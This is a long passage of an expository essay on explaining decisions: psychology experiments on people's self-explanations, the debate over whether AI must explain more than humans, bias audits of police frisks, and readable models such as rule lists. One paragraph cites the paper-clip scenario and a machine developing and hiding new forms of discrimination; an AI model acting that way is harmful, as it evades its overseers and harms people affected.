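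Two recent classifications of explanation differ on whether it includes justifying the decision. Debevoise separates five kinds of explainability, which cover the process, the design of the model, the data, the model's inner workings, and the rationale, meaning the main factors behind a decision. Its example is a letter refusing a mortgage because of a low credit score, high debts relative to income and insufficient collateral. The letter gives the rationale, and the firm argues that the applicant does not need the inner workings. None of the five kinds is an argument that the refusal was right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) allows for such an argument in its list of four functions of an explanation: to say what influenced the outcome, why the standards are just, how to correct or review the result, and which person approved it and who supervises it. An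 explanation can perform one of these functions without performing the others, so a list of how much each input factor contributed is not a legal or ethical justification.

Some apparent disagreements arise because writers have different people in mind as the ones asking for an explanation. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that for the public to accept AI systems as rightful authorities, it needs published principles, short letters giving reasons in plain language, and a real chance to have decisions reviewed, but not a technical account of how the system produced every output. *Beyond Explanation*, by contrast, insists on access for testing. A society could want both, since someone fighting a refusal in court needs evidence that the general public does not. But Abiri's standard would be too weak by itself. He relies on research showing that people accept even unfavourable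 decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand, and a clear letter that gives the wrong reason might have the same effect.

### What to ask before choosing a method

- *Who is asking?* Find out what they can already see and how much technical detail they can use.
- *Is the question about one case or the whole system?* If it is about one case, ask which other outcome they expected.
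- *Do they want the cause or a justification?* If they want both, check that the justification relies on the facts that actually produced the decision.
- *What will they do with the answer?* Someone who wants to reapply needs a change she can make, and someone who wants to appeal needs a fact or a rule she can dispute.

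## Testing how well people can explain their own decisions

Someone who is refused a loan can ask the loan officer why, and most people assume that the officer knows. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1970s. They usually set up a decision so that they know at least one factor that influenced it, then ask the person for reasons and check whether the person mentions that factor. The reasons a person gives for their own decision are a self-explanation, which psychologists call a confabulation when it is sincere but false.

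### Reasons that leave out the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known test, in which interviewers asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none of them mentioned position when asked why. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually all of them denied it. The researchers found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with smell.

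In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the linked answer (here, Tide), from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mothers used it.

People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had made the scene more moving. When students who had read the shortened version saw the missing passage, they predicted much the same effect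 as the others had reported.

Because the readers' reports matched other people's guesses, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by applying a theory about what would plausibly cause it, not by observing their own thinking. An outsider could apply the same theory. The theory gives the right answer when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of her past default will probably say so, but one who refuses her because of her accent may sincerely blame the default.

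Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses in their work. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And if a factor raises a response from 10% to 20%, about half of the people who give that response would have given it anyway, so some of the students who named their mother's detergent as the reason were probably right. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner added that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to hints about what the experimenters wanted.

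### Whether the shoppers were wrong

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the stocking study does not show that position unconsciously influenced shoppers' choices. Shoppers tend to examine items from left to right. If they compare each pair with the one before and prefer the current pair when it is no worse, they will always choose the right-most of several identical pairs. Position then matters only because it sets the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who says she chose on quality has described her rule correctly. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the study tested whether people knew what had caused their thinking,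 not whether they could observe the thinking itself.

This is a good defence of the shopper's self-knowledge, but it would not help a loan applicant much, because people can know their own reasons without knowing what decided the outcome. Suppose a loan officer compares each file with the previous one, and the applicant's file follows an unusually strong one. The officer says that her file looked weak, which is an honest and accurate report of the comparison. But the officer cannot tell her that she would have got the loan if a clerk had stacked the files differently.

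Newell and Shanks also argue that, to test self-knowledge fairly, researchers should ask about things that bear directly on the decision, ask during it or straight afterwards, give people the same cues they had when deciding, and avoid pressure towards a particular answer. In the areas they reviewed, they found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions. Some psychologists rejected this conclusion and accused them of sampling the literature selectively.

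### Explaining a choice one did not make

Researchers can avoid the argument about causes by asking people to explain a decision they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

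After the researchers excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time. Adding every swap they identified in an interview afterwards, even if they also suspected photographs that nobody had swapped, brought the total to no more than 26%. Even with unlimited time and less similar faces, people noticed at most 27% of swaps on the spot. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness".

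Independent raters compared the reasons people gave for swapped faces with the reasons they gave for real choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, so those reasons cannot have produced the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as a smile, although the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Many answers were too general to match to either face.

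The experiment shows that ordinary people can confabulate fluently, and that a listener may be unable to tell from the way they talk. It does not show how often people confabulate about choices they really made. The stakes were low, and participants had no reason to suspect anything. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. Still, of the participants who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed such a trick.

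People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that participants confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action.

### Comparing stated weights with actual weights

A more direct test compares how much each fact counts in someone's decisions with how much the person says it counts. A researcher could give a loan officer 100 made-up files, record which ones the officer approves, and calculate the weight for each fact that best reproduces those decisions. The officer would then say how much each fact counted.

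Suppose the officer divides 100 points into 50 for a past default, 30 for steady income and 20 for a long-standing address, while the officer's decisions imply weights of 70, 20 and 10. Researchers usually summarise the match with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers follow exactly the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. Here it is 0.98 because the officer got the order and rough spacing right. But the officer understated the weight of the default by 20 points, so a high correlation does not mean that the stated weights are correct.

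Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran this kind of test on Americans recruited online, 300 per experiment. In two experiments, people made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent, each with nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The average correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home experiments and 0.57 in the film experiment. The average gap between the weights was small, at 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, on a scale from −1 to 1.

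About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these people lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had weighed everything or looked only at what mattered most. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

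If Nisbett and Wilson were right, a well-informed stranger should do as well. So Morris and colleagues showed each of several hundred observers the choices of one earlier participant and paid them to work out that participant's weights. The people who had made the choices did better, by 0.17 in average correlation for homes and 0.25 for films, although they weren't paid for accuracy. This is good evidence that people have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. The result would have surprised most specialists. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, their mean answer was 0.44, and only three said 0.80.

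The conditions made the task easier for the participants, though. The researchers told them from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and gave them a list of the attributes that might have mattered. An officer who has to explain one refusal six months later has neither advantage. Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest.

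Influences that people would not list as reasons are a harder test. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases. One was anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. The correlation between how strongly people said each bias had affected them and how strongly it really had was between 0.3 and 0.45. That is well above zero, which counts against the strongest version of Nisbett and Wilson's claim, but well below the figures for homes. (Researchers have since put language models through a similar comparison of stated and actual weights, as Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Interpretability*.)

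### Doctors, stockbrokers and other professionals

Findings from students and online volunteers may not apply to people who make the same kind of decision every day. Much of the evidence on professionals is older, and Newell and Shanks dispute the usual interpretation that it shows experts have poor insight into their own decisions.

Slovic and colleagues (1972) asked 13 professional stockbrokers how much weight they gave each factor when choosing shares, compared their answers with the weights calculated from their choices, and found a correlation of only 0.34. In studies like this, professionals tend to overstate minor factors and understate major ones, like the officer who gave the default 50 points when it was worth 70. Newell and Shanks reply that the stated weights come from a single answer at the end, while the calculated weights draw on every decision. Professionals may also confuse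 how much a factor matters in the world with how much they relied on it.

Another example, from Harries and colleagues (2000), shows how a test can make a competent professional look ignorant. A doctor judging the risk of high blood pressure might use a patient's weight and a blood pressure reading interchangeably, because the two usually go together in real patients. But researchers often make up patients in whom the two don't go together. The doctor relies sometimes on one and sometimes on the other, so the researchers calculate a moderate weight for each, while the doctor says that both are very important.

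Harries and colleagues also tested 32 family doctors who had decided whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts showing how much weight a doctor had given to the facts, one calculated from their own decisions and the rest from other doctors'. They picked the three charts that seemed closest to their own weights. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The doctors therefore had some insight into how they decided, but about half did not recognise their own chart. Recognising a chart is also easier than explaining a decision to a patient.

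Interviews may reveal more about how experts make decisions than rating scales do. Ikomi and Guion (2000) interviewed 19 flight instructors about how they made their judgments. For 12 of them, the policy they described predicted their judgments better than the weights the researchers had calculated from their decisions.

The closest evidence on recruitment comes from beginners. Evans and colleagues (2003) trained people to predict from test scores how well imaginary candidates would suit a job, and concluded that the participants had learned largely without awareness. Newell and Shanks object that participants rated the tests only after making 40 more predictions, and had done three tasks that all labelled the tests with the same letters, so they could easily have mixed the tests up. In a similar task, Lagnado and colleagues (2006) had people rate their reliance on each fact after every prediction,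 and the ratings closely matched their actual reliance.

Comparable tests of judges and working recruiters are hard to find, so any claim about whether judges know their own reasons is an extrapolation from other groups. Judges differ from most of those groups because they have to write down many of their reasons.

### How well other people think they understand a decision

Most people never see such tests, and they feel they understand human decision-makers fairly well. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three experiments, each with about 400 online participants. The experiments concerned a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, and a radiologist looking for joint disease in a scan. In each experiment, half of the participants were asked about an algorithm doing the job instead. Participants rated how well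 they understood the process from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some rated it straight away, while others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they could not.

| Who decides | Human, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or algorithm | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
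| Recruiter or algorithm | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist or algorithm | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered people's ratings of their own understanding much more for the human than for the algorithm. The gap between the two shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19 for the judge, from 1.52 to 0.33 for the radiologist, and from 1.77 to 0.80 for the recruiter, so people still believed they understood recruiters somewhat better than the algorithm.

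Bonezzi and colleagues think that people project their own thinking onto a judge by imagining how they would make the decision and assuming the judge does something similar. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very hard. Participants who were told it was easy rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 for the others. Ratings for the algorithm hardly differed (3.96 and 3.99). People's ratings of how well they understood their own way of deciding also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than for the algorithm (0.48).

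In another experiment, participants rated how well they understood the decision process of a radiologist or an algorithm, tried to explain it, and rated their understanding again. Ratings for the radiologist fell by 1.06 points, but by only 0.36 among people who had first described how they differed from a radiologist, because those people had claimed less understanding to begin with. The same exercise had no significant effect for the algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues say projection is only part of the cause, since some of the illusion of understanding remained.

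These experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision. They did not compare participants' explanations with what judges or radiologists do, so the results show that people's confidence is poorly founded, but not that these professionals are impossible to understand. Participants also had no information about the particular judge or radiologist, and a judge's written reasons might have given them some real understanding.

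People may trust a judge without claiming to know how the judge makes decisions. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, points out that judges get their jobs through long training and competition, so people may take a judge's career as evidence of sound decisions. A good track record could support trust in an algorithm in the same way. Bonezzi and colleagues ask whether the demands on algorithms are too strict, but the answer depends on more than how well people feel they understand algorithms.

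### When to believe an officer's reasons

People's accounts of their own decisions are partly accurate, and how accurate depends on the task. An officer who says that the past default decided the matter is fairly credible if the form asks about defaults, the officer checks that entry in every file, and the reason was written down at the time. The same officer's claim that the applicant's accent made no difference deserves less weight, even if the officer is honest, since the shoppers who denied being influenced by position were presumably sincere too. The officer's confidence adds little, because people in the card-trick experiment sounded just as sure when explaining their supposed choice of faces they had rejected.

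A bank that wants better evidence can test the officer by mixing made-up files into the ordinary pile. Suppose it adds 40 pairs of files that match in everything important except a past default, with different names and small changes of wording so that the officer does not recognise the second file. If the officer approves 30 of the 40 files without a default and 5 of the 40 with one, the default counts heavily, as the officer said. The bank can then run the same test with pairs that differ only in whether the applicant's name sounds foreign, and put similar files at different places in the pile to check whether order affects the decisions.

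This would show how the officer tends to decide, but not why the officer refused this applicant. An officer who is usually harsh on defaults could still have turned her down for some other reason.

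## Deciding whether machines must explain more than people do

A bank usually accepts a sentence or two from a loan officer on why they refused someone, even though those reasons may leave out what decided the matter. Many proposals for regulating AI would require a program to explain much more. In 2018, for example, a committee of the House of Lords, the UK's upper chamber, said that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call this a double standard, and much of the later debate responds to them.

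### The argument for a single standard

Their argument has five steps:

1. People explain their decisions by giving reasons, such as the facts they considered and how much weight each one had. They do not explain how their brains produced the decision.
2. These reasons are often incomplete or mistaken, but we accept them as good enough for most practical purposes.
3. How much a decision-maker must disclose should depend on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine decides.
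4. AI systems can give reasons of the same kind.
5. So a machine owes the kind of reasons that people give, and normally no more.

An example of step 4 is a letter from a car insurer that lists which facts counted for and against a customer, or tells her that she would have got the lowest price if at most 10% of her driving had been at night. Such letters explain a decision by what the decision-maker believed and wanted, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

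Requiring machines to explain more than people do can also cause harm. The House of Lords committee wanted regulators in areas such as law, medicine and finance to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate. But if the opaque system makes fewer mistakes, insisting on a transparent one means more people are wrongly refused, treated or jailed. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites research suggesting how large this harm could be. In New York, a program that ranked defendants by risk could in principle allow courts to jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. This is an estimate, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The finding is also an argument against requiring transparency only if a program that people can read would do worse.

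Zerilli and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that a single program can make decisions about millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that step 3 already demands more of any decision-maker with that much reach. Another objection is that a person who decides badly may face dismissal or disgrace, while a program cannot. They reply that people need such threats because they, unlike programs, can be tempted to decide badly. This second reply is weaker, because the bank that built the program can also be tempted. The bank therefore has to face penalties, and a court cannot impose them without evidence of what the bank did.

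They also allowed that a stricter standard might be justified where machines could do much better than people, to get the best performance from them. They didn't apply this exception to transparency because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

### Questions that only a program can answer

Kleinberg and his co-authors, who are economists, a computer scientist and a lawyer, argue that a program's decisions can be easier to examine than a person's. They agree that nobody can tell what a trained program will do by reading its code, but an investigator can run it, change one fact about an applicant and run it again. A hiring manager who is asked how he would have treated the same applicant if she had been a man can only guess. Comparing the people he did hire may not help either. A firm that has filled a job 10 times in five years, and can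 name 20 qualifications that might matter, has too few cases to show whether it treated similar people alike.

An investigator can also examine how the firm built the program. Kleinberg and colleagues point to the choice of what to predict, the choice of facts to feed in, and the training itself. Suppose a police force trains a hiring program on the records of past officers. If the program predicts arrests, it will favour applicants who would make many arrests over those who would get on well with the neighbourhood. Someone had to write down that target before training could start, so an investigator doesn't have to infer it from the hiring results. If the firm hands over its data, an outsider can repeat the training. If the outsider's program is much more accurate than the firm's, that suggests the firm was careless or tampered with its program.

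This works only if the firm keeps the data and the model and lets someone test them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect than it is now. Their approach suits decisions that an organisation makes many times, such as hiring and lending, but not systems that retrain constantly and leave no fixed version to examine.

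Changing one fact at a time can also miss indirect use of race. If a lending program isn't given an applicant's race, changing it won't affect the decision, but the program may use her neighbourhood as a stand-in. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, describe a test that can catch this. For lending, it would compare how often the bank approves people from different groups who are equally likely to repay.

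The test works on people too. Jung and colleagues applied it to 2.2 million stops between 2008 and 2011 in which New York police decided whether to frisk a pedestrian for weapons. They used the first two years of stops to estimate how likely a person was to be armed, given the details recorded, then applied those estimates to the last two years. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Among people who were equally likely to be armed, the gap was about 15 percentage points. It stayed large even when the researchers allowed for substantial errors in their estimates.

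A conventional analysis, which adjusts for everything the officers recorded, put the gap at only 3 to 4 points. One recorded item, "furtive movements", is correlated with race but poorly predicts whether someone has a weapon. Adjusting for it as if it were a legitimate reason for a frisk hid most of the disparity.

This weakens step 2 of the argument for a single standard. Officers had to record their reasons on a standard form after every stop, and anyone who accepted those reasons would have missed most of the problem. It also narrows the difference between people and machines, because investigators can audit people too when there are many decisions, a consistent record and a known outcome. But they cannot tell from one frisk whether the officer would have done the same to a white pedestrian.

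The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that machines should by default be more transparent than people, because they are often easier to examine. Their argument assumes that a decision should be as transparent as reasonable effort can make it, which they say Zerilli and colleagues accept. People also have a right to privacy that machines lack, so an investigator may look through a program's activations but not an officer's thoughts. These are good reasons to require more transparency from machines, even if machines decide as well as people do.

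### The Boeing 737 MAX

Günther and Kasirzadeh's main example of when reasons are not enough is the October 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8, which killed 189 people. A second aircraft of the same type crashed in a very similar way within six months, according to Perspicuous Computing (2021), a research project on understandable software. On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor reported the wrong angle, and a program that could adjust the aircraft's angle responded by pushing the nose down.

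From the intentional stance, the program lowered the plane's nose because it believed the nose was too high. That explanation makes the program's action look like a reasonable response to bad information, but it leaves out the design fault that allowed one broken sensor to cause a disaster. Investigators needed to know how the parts worked together, and engineers needed the same knowledge to prevent another crash.

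Zerilli and colleagues could reply that people get the same treatment when something goes wrong with them. Günther and Kasirzadeh themselves give the example of people who swear involuntarily because of a neurological disorder, which a doctor explains by the disorder and not by a wish to insult anyone. In their view, the remaining difference is practical. Engineers usually know much more about a program's design than anyone knows about how a brain produces a decision, so we can ask for a design explanation more often.

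The aircraft example is limited in two ways. First, the program followed rules that engineers had written, so its design could be explained, but nobody can supply a similar explanation of a large trained network just because a regulator demands one. Second, the people who needed to know the design were investigators and engineers. A loan applicant needs more than the program's reasons only in some cases, such as when the default on her file belongs to another customer and someone has to trace the entry.

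Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that people are more responsible for what a program does than for what a colleague does, because they can redesign the program but not the colleague. This is a good reason for the bank to test the program's design and correct its faults, but it does not follow that the bank must explain the design to every applicant. The bank is also partly responsible for its officers, since it selects and trains them.

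Their last objection is to step 4. Some networks, like the imaginary dog-recogniser with its nameless combination of pixels, may have no reasons to state, because no belief we could attribute to them would help us predict what they do next. A separate program might offer an approximate reason in ordinary words, but we could not check it against a quantity we don't understand.

How much this matters depends on the inputs. A network that reads a loan form may combine the entries in ways nobody can name, but the entries themselves are things like income and past defaults, so "without the default you would have been approved" is still true and useful. The matching statement about an image, "if this pixel had been blue, the answer would have changed", may be true but helps hardly anyone. Holding people and machines to a single standard based on reasons is therefore more realistic for forms than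 for scans.

### Mistakes that people know how to expect

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill (2024) is willing to grant that opaque machines are as transparent as people, but he objects that what is hidden in a machine may be more dangerous than what is hidden in a person. Human opacity is stable, much the same in everyone, and relatively safe. Machines change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Some researchers fear that an opaque machine might carry out its instructions with disastrous results, as in the well-known example of an AI system that turns the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker would choose to do that. People also discriminate in predictable ways, while a machine could develop new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them.

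The paper clip example has little bearing on a program that can only approve or refuse a loan. It is more relevant to a system that can send messages, spend money or write its own software, because the more a system can do, the harder it is for its users to foresee every way it might go wrong. So Hill gives a reason to ask more of systems that can do many things, but not of every opaque program.

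His point about discrimination does apply to the loan program. A bank that suspects its officers of disliking foreign accents knows what to test, but it may never think to test whether its network marks people down for a combination of postcode, phone type and application time that happens to pick out one ethnic group. A comparison of equally risky applicants, like the one Jung and colleagues made, could reveal the disparity even if nobody guessed how the network produced it. The bank would need to know each applicant's ethnic group, and many banks do not collect that information.

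Hill probably overstates how safe familiar mistakes are. Racial bias in policing was already a familiar idea in 2008, yet a disparity in frisks still appeared in the records of two million stops. A bank can also make its program more consistent than its staff by keeping one version and switching off any random element, so that the same file always gets the same answer.

Hill himself says that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, if it changed as slowly as people do, and if we had watched it long enough to predict it. That suggests adjusting the standard over time. A new system, or an old one in a new setting, needs closer examination and a limited trial. Once a fixed version has a long record in one job, being a machine is a weaker reason to treat it differently.

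### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Uwe Peters (2023) also defends people, arguing that although they sometimes invent reasons, stating a reason changes what they do next. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires someone with just as little, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she has a motive to apply the stated reason in later decisions. Philosophers call this effect *mindshaping*. An officer's reason for a refusal may therefore be a fair guide to later refusals even if it explains the current one poorly.

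Peters supports this with follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments, in which people explained choices they had not made. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with faces. When participants later chose between the same faces, they were more likely to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments on political opinions, the first with 140 people. They misled some participants about the answers they had just given, and many did not notice and defended the opposite view. Their opinions were still shifted a week later, especially if they had given reasons. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) likewise concludes that inventing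 reasons plays an important part in the change.

After-the-fact explanations of a machine have no such effect. Typically one program makes the decision and another produces a plausible reason for it, without changing the first program. Suppose 100 loan applicants all have a steady income, and half of them have a past default. The toy model refuses those 50 and approves the rest. Of the 50 with a default, 45 have recently moved house, compared with 5 of the others. An explanation program that attributes refusals to recent moves will predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly, although moving never affects the outcome. A refused applicant who believes the explanation could stay in the same home for years, apply again, and get the same answer. The explanation will stay wrong until someone corrects it.

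The example also shows a weakness in Zerilli's later proposal to accept explanations of a machine if they predict its decisions at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. An explanation can meet that standard and still name the wrong factor.

The experiments Peters relies on show that people come to prefer a face or a policy they have defended, but not that loan officers apply the reasons they give to later applications. Peters infers that they do from how rarely people accuse each other of inconsistency. But such accusations depend on someone seeing more than one decision, and refused applicants do not see each other's files. An officer who dislikes an accent can cite past defaults when refusing applicants who have it and overlook defaults in everyone else. Stated reasons should bind officials more where colleagues or higher courts compare decisions, and Peters does think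 the effect is strongest where such checks are strong, as in medicine and the courts. Even there, it does not help a person who has already received a false reason.

A bank can also use an external check to hold its program to the stated reasons for its decisions. Before it sends a letter giving a past default as the reason for a refusal, it can run the application again without the default. If the program still rejects the application, the bank holds back the letter and looks for the real cause. Peters objects that forcing an opaque model to follow its explanations would make it pointless, since the simpler explanation program could then make the decisions itself. That is true if every decision has to fit a simple rule, but checking one stated reason against one decision leaves the model as complex as before.

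Large language models are slightly different because they can produce both the decision and the reason, and what they write becomes input for what they write next. If a model refuses one applicant because of a past default, that reason may affect its decision on a second applicant in the same conversation. But the reason doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the bank stores it and supplies it again, or trains the model on it. A bank that starts a new conversation for each applicant without doing either gets no consistency from the model's earlier reasons.

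Even within one conversation, someone has to check that the stated reason affected the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a language model's account of a decision needs support from a test suited to the particular claim before it counts as an explanation, even if the account is plausible and predicts well. For instance, a record of where someone looked may support a claim about what caught their attention, but would be irrelevant to a study of old policy decisions. It would be fair to require the same kind of support for an officer's account.

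In *Living with Uncertainty*, a later article about science, Peters (2024) suggests that full transparency may be too much to ask before trusting an AI system's results, since scientists working without AI also have to accept some risk of being wrong.

### A test for choosing the standard

Step 3 of the argument holds up well. The stakes should set a minimum for everyone, and a machine should owe more only where there is a specific reason. These questions help to find one:

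1. *What would a person have to provide?* The machine should provide at least that. If an officer's letter must state the main reasons, the program's letter must too.
2. *Is that enough, even from a person?* If people's stated reasons could hide a serious disparity, the remedy is to audit the people as well, and not to excuse the machine.
3. *What else can the machine provide cheaply?* Stored versions, logs and repeated runs often cost little, so an organisation needs a good excuse for refusing them.
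4. *How well do people know the ways in which it fails?* The newer the system and the more it can do, the more its developers should have to show about its design before anyone relies on it.
5. *Must someone decide whether to follow its advice?* Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that explanations should support the autonomy of the people who use a system as well as the trust of those it affects. A loan officer who gets only a score cannot tell when to overrule it.
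6. *Would the demand keep out a better decision-maker?* Whoever says so should have to compare the errors of both on similar cases. If the opaque system really is better, regulators can ask for other evidence that it is safe and fair.

Cheon treats the duty to make algorithms explicable as one that other duties can outweigh, which fits the last question. (Some philosophers think that an accurate system can still wrong people by failing to give their case proper consideration, as Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue.)

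The answers differ a good deal from one kind of decision to another:

| Decision | What a person should provide | What a machine should add |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a film | A reason, if anyone asks | Usually nothing |
| Refusing a loan | The main reasons, written down at the time, and a way to appeal | A repeat run without the fact that the letter blames, and a stored copy of the version used |
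| Jailing someone before trial | Written reasons, review by another judge, and checks for patterns across many cases | Access for outsiders to the training data and the model, and error rates for each group |
| Controlling an aircraft | Proof of training and skill, and cooperation with investigators after an accident | An account of the design before the first flight, including what happens when each sensor fails |

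When an organisation makes a decision only once, such as whether to close a particular hospital, it has no similar past cases on which to train a reliable model or check its errors. Running the model again shows only whether it gives the same answer. Anyone who used a machine for such a decision would have to defend the decision with an argument others could examine, just as if they had made it themselves.

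## Choosing a model that people can read directly

A bank can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a model small enough for a person to follow from the loan application to the decision. The bank could write its loan rule as any of four common kinds of model.

- *A score card* gives points for each fact and compares the total with a cut-off. The toy model is one. A reader adds up the lines that apply and gets 50 for the applicant, 10 short of what she needs.
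- *A rule list* is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits decides the case: "If there is a past default, refuse. Otherwise, if there is a steady income, approve. Otherwise, refuse." The applicant's case ends at the first rule.
- *A decision tree* is a flowchart of questions. This one would ask about a past default and then, if there is none, about income. The reader follows one path and can ignore the rest.
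- *An additive model* also adds up points, but each input factor can have its own curve. The bank might give two points for each year at an address, up to five years, and none after that. The reader needs one graph per factor. A strictly additive model could not include the 20-point bonus for having both a steady income and a long-standing address, though some versions allow a few pairs like this.

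The rule list and the tree make the same decision as the toy model in all eight possible cases. So does a shorter score card that starts at 30, adds 30 for a steady income and subtracts 40 for a past default. The bank loses nothing by using the shorter card if it only approves or refuses people. If it also offered a lower interest rate to anyone with more than 80 points, the shorter card would not work, because nobody can score more than 60 on it.

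### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making serious decisions should use models like these instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. By an explanation she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original perfectly, the organisation could use it instead of the original. If it doesn't match perfectly, it gets some of the original's decisions wrong, and an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time does so for one person in ten.

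The bank could check whether the two agree about a particular applicant, but they may agree for different reasons, as with the explanation program that attributed refusals to house moves. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data she has studied. An imitation could therefore predict the model's outputs fairly well from race, and give race as the reason a black defendant was rated high-risk, even though the model never used it.

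Rudin's argument is sound against imitations of a whole model, but weaker against narrower statements such as "without the default, the bank would have approved you", which can be exactly true without reproducing the model. She answers that such a statement does not help someone who knows a relevant fact that the model ignores. Suppose a loan officer learns that an illness led to the applicant's default. With the score card, the officer can see that the default took 40 points off the applicant's score and that illness is not a factor, and can judge whether to make an exception. With an opaque score, the officer cannot tell how much the illness should change the score, or whether the score already reflects it.

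### Predicting who will be arrested again

Researchers have tested readable models most publicly against COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses up to 137 facts to give a score from 1 to 10. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company published it. COMPAS is a black box because the formula is a trade secret.

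Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model that anyone can read would do as well. Their program, CORELS, learned this rule list from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
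3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

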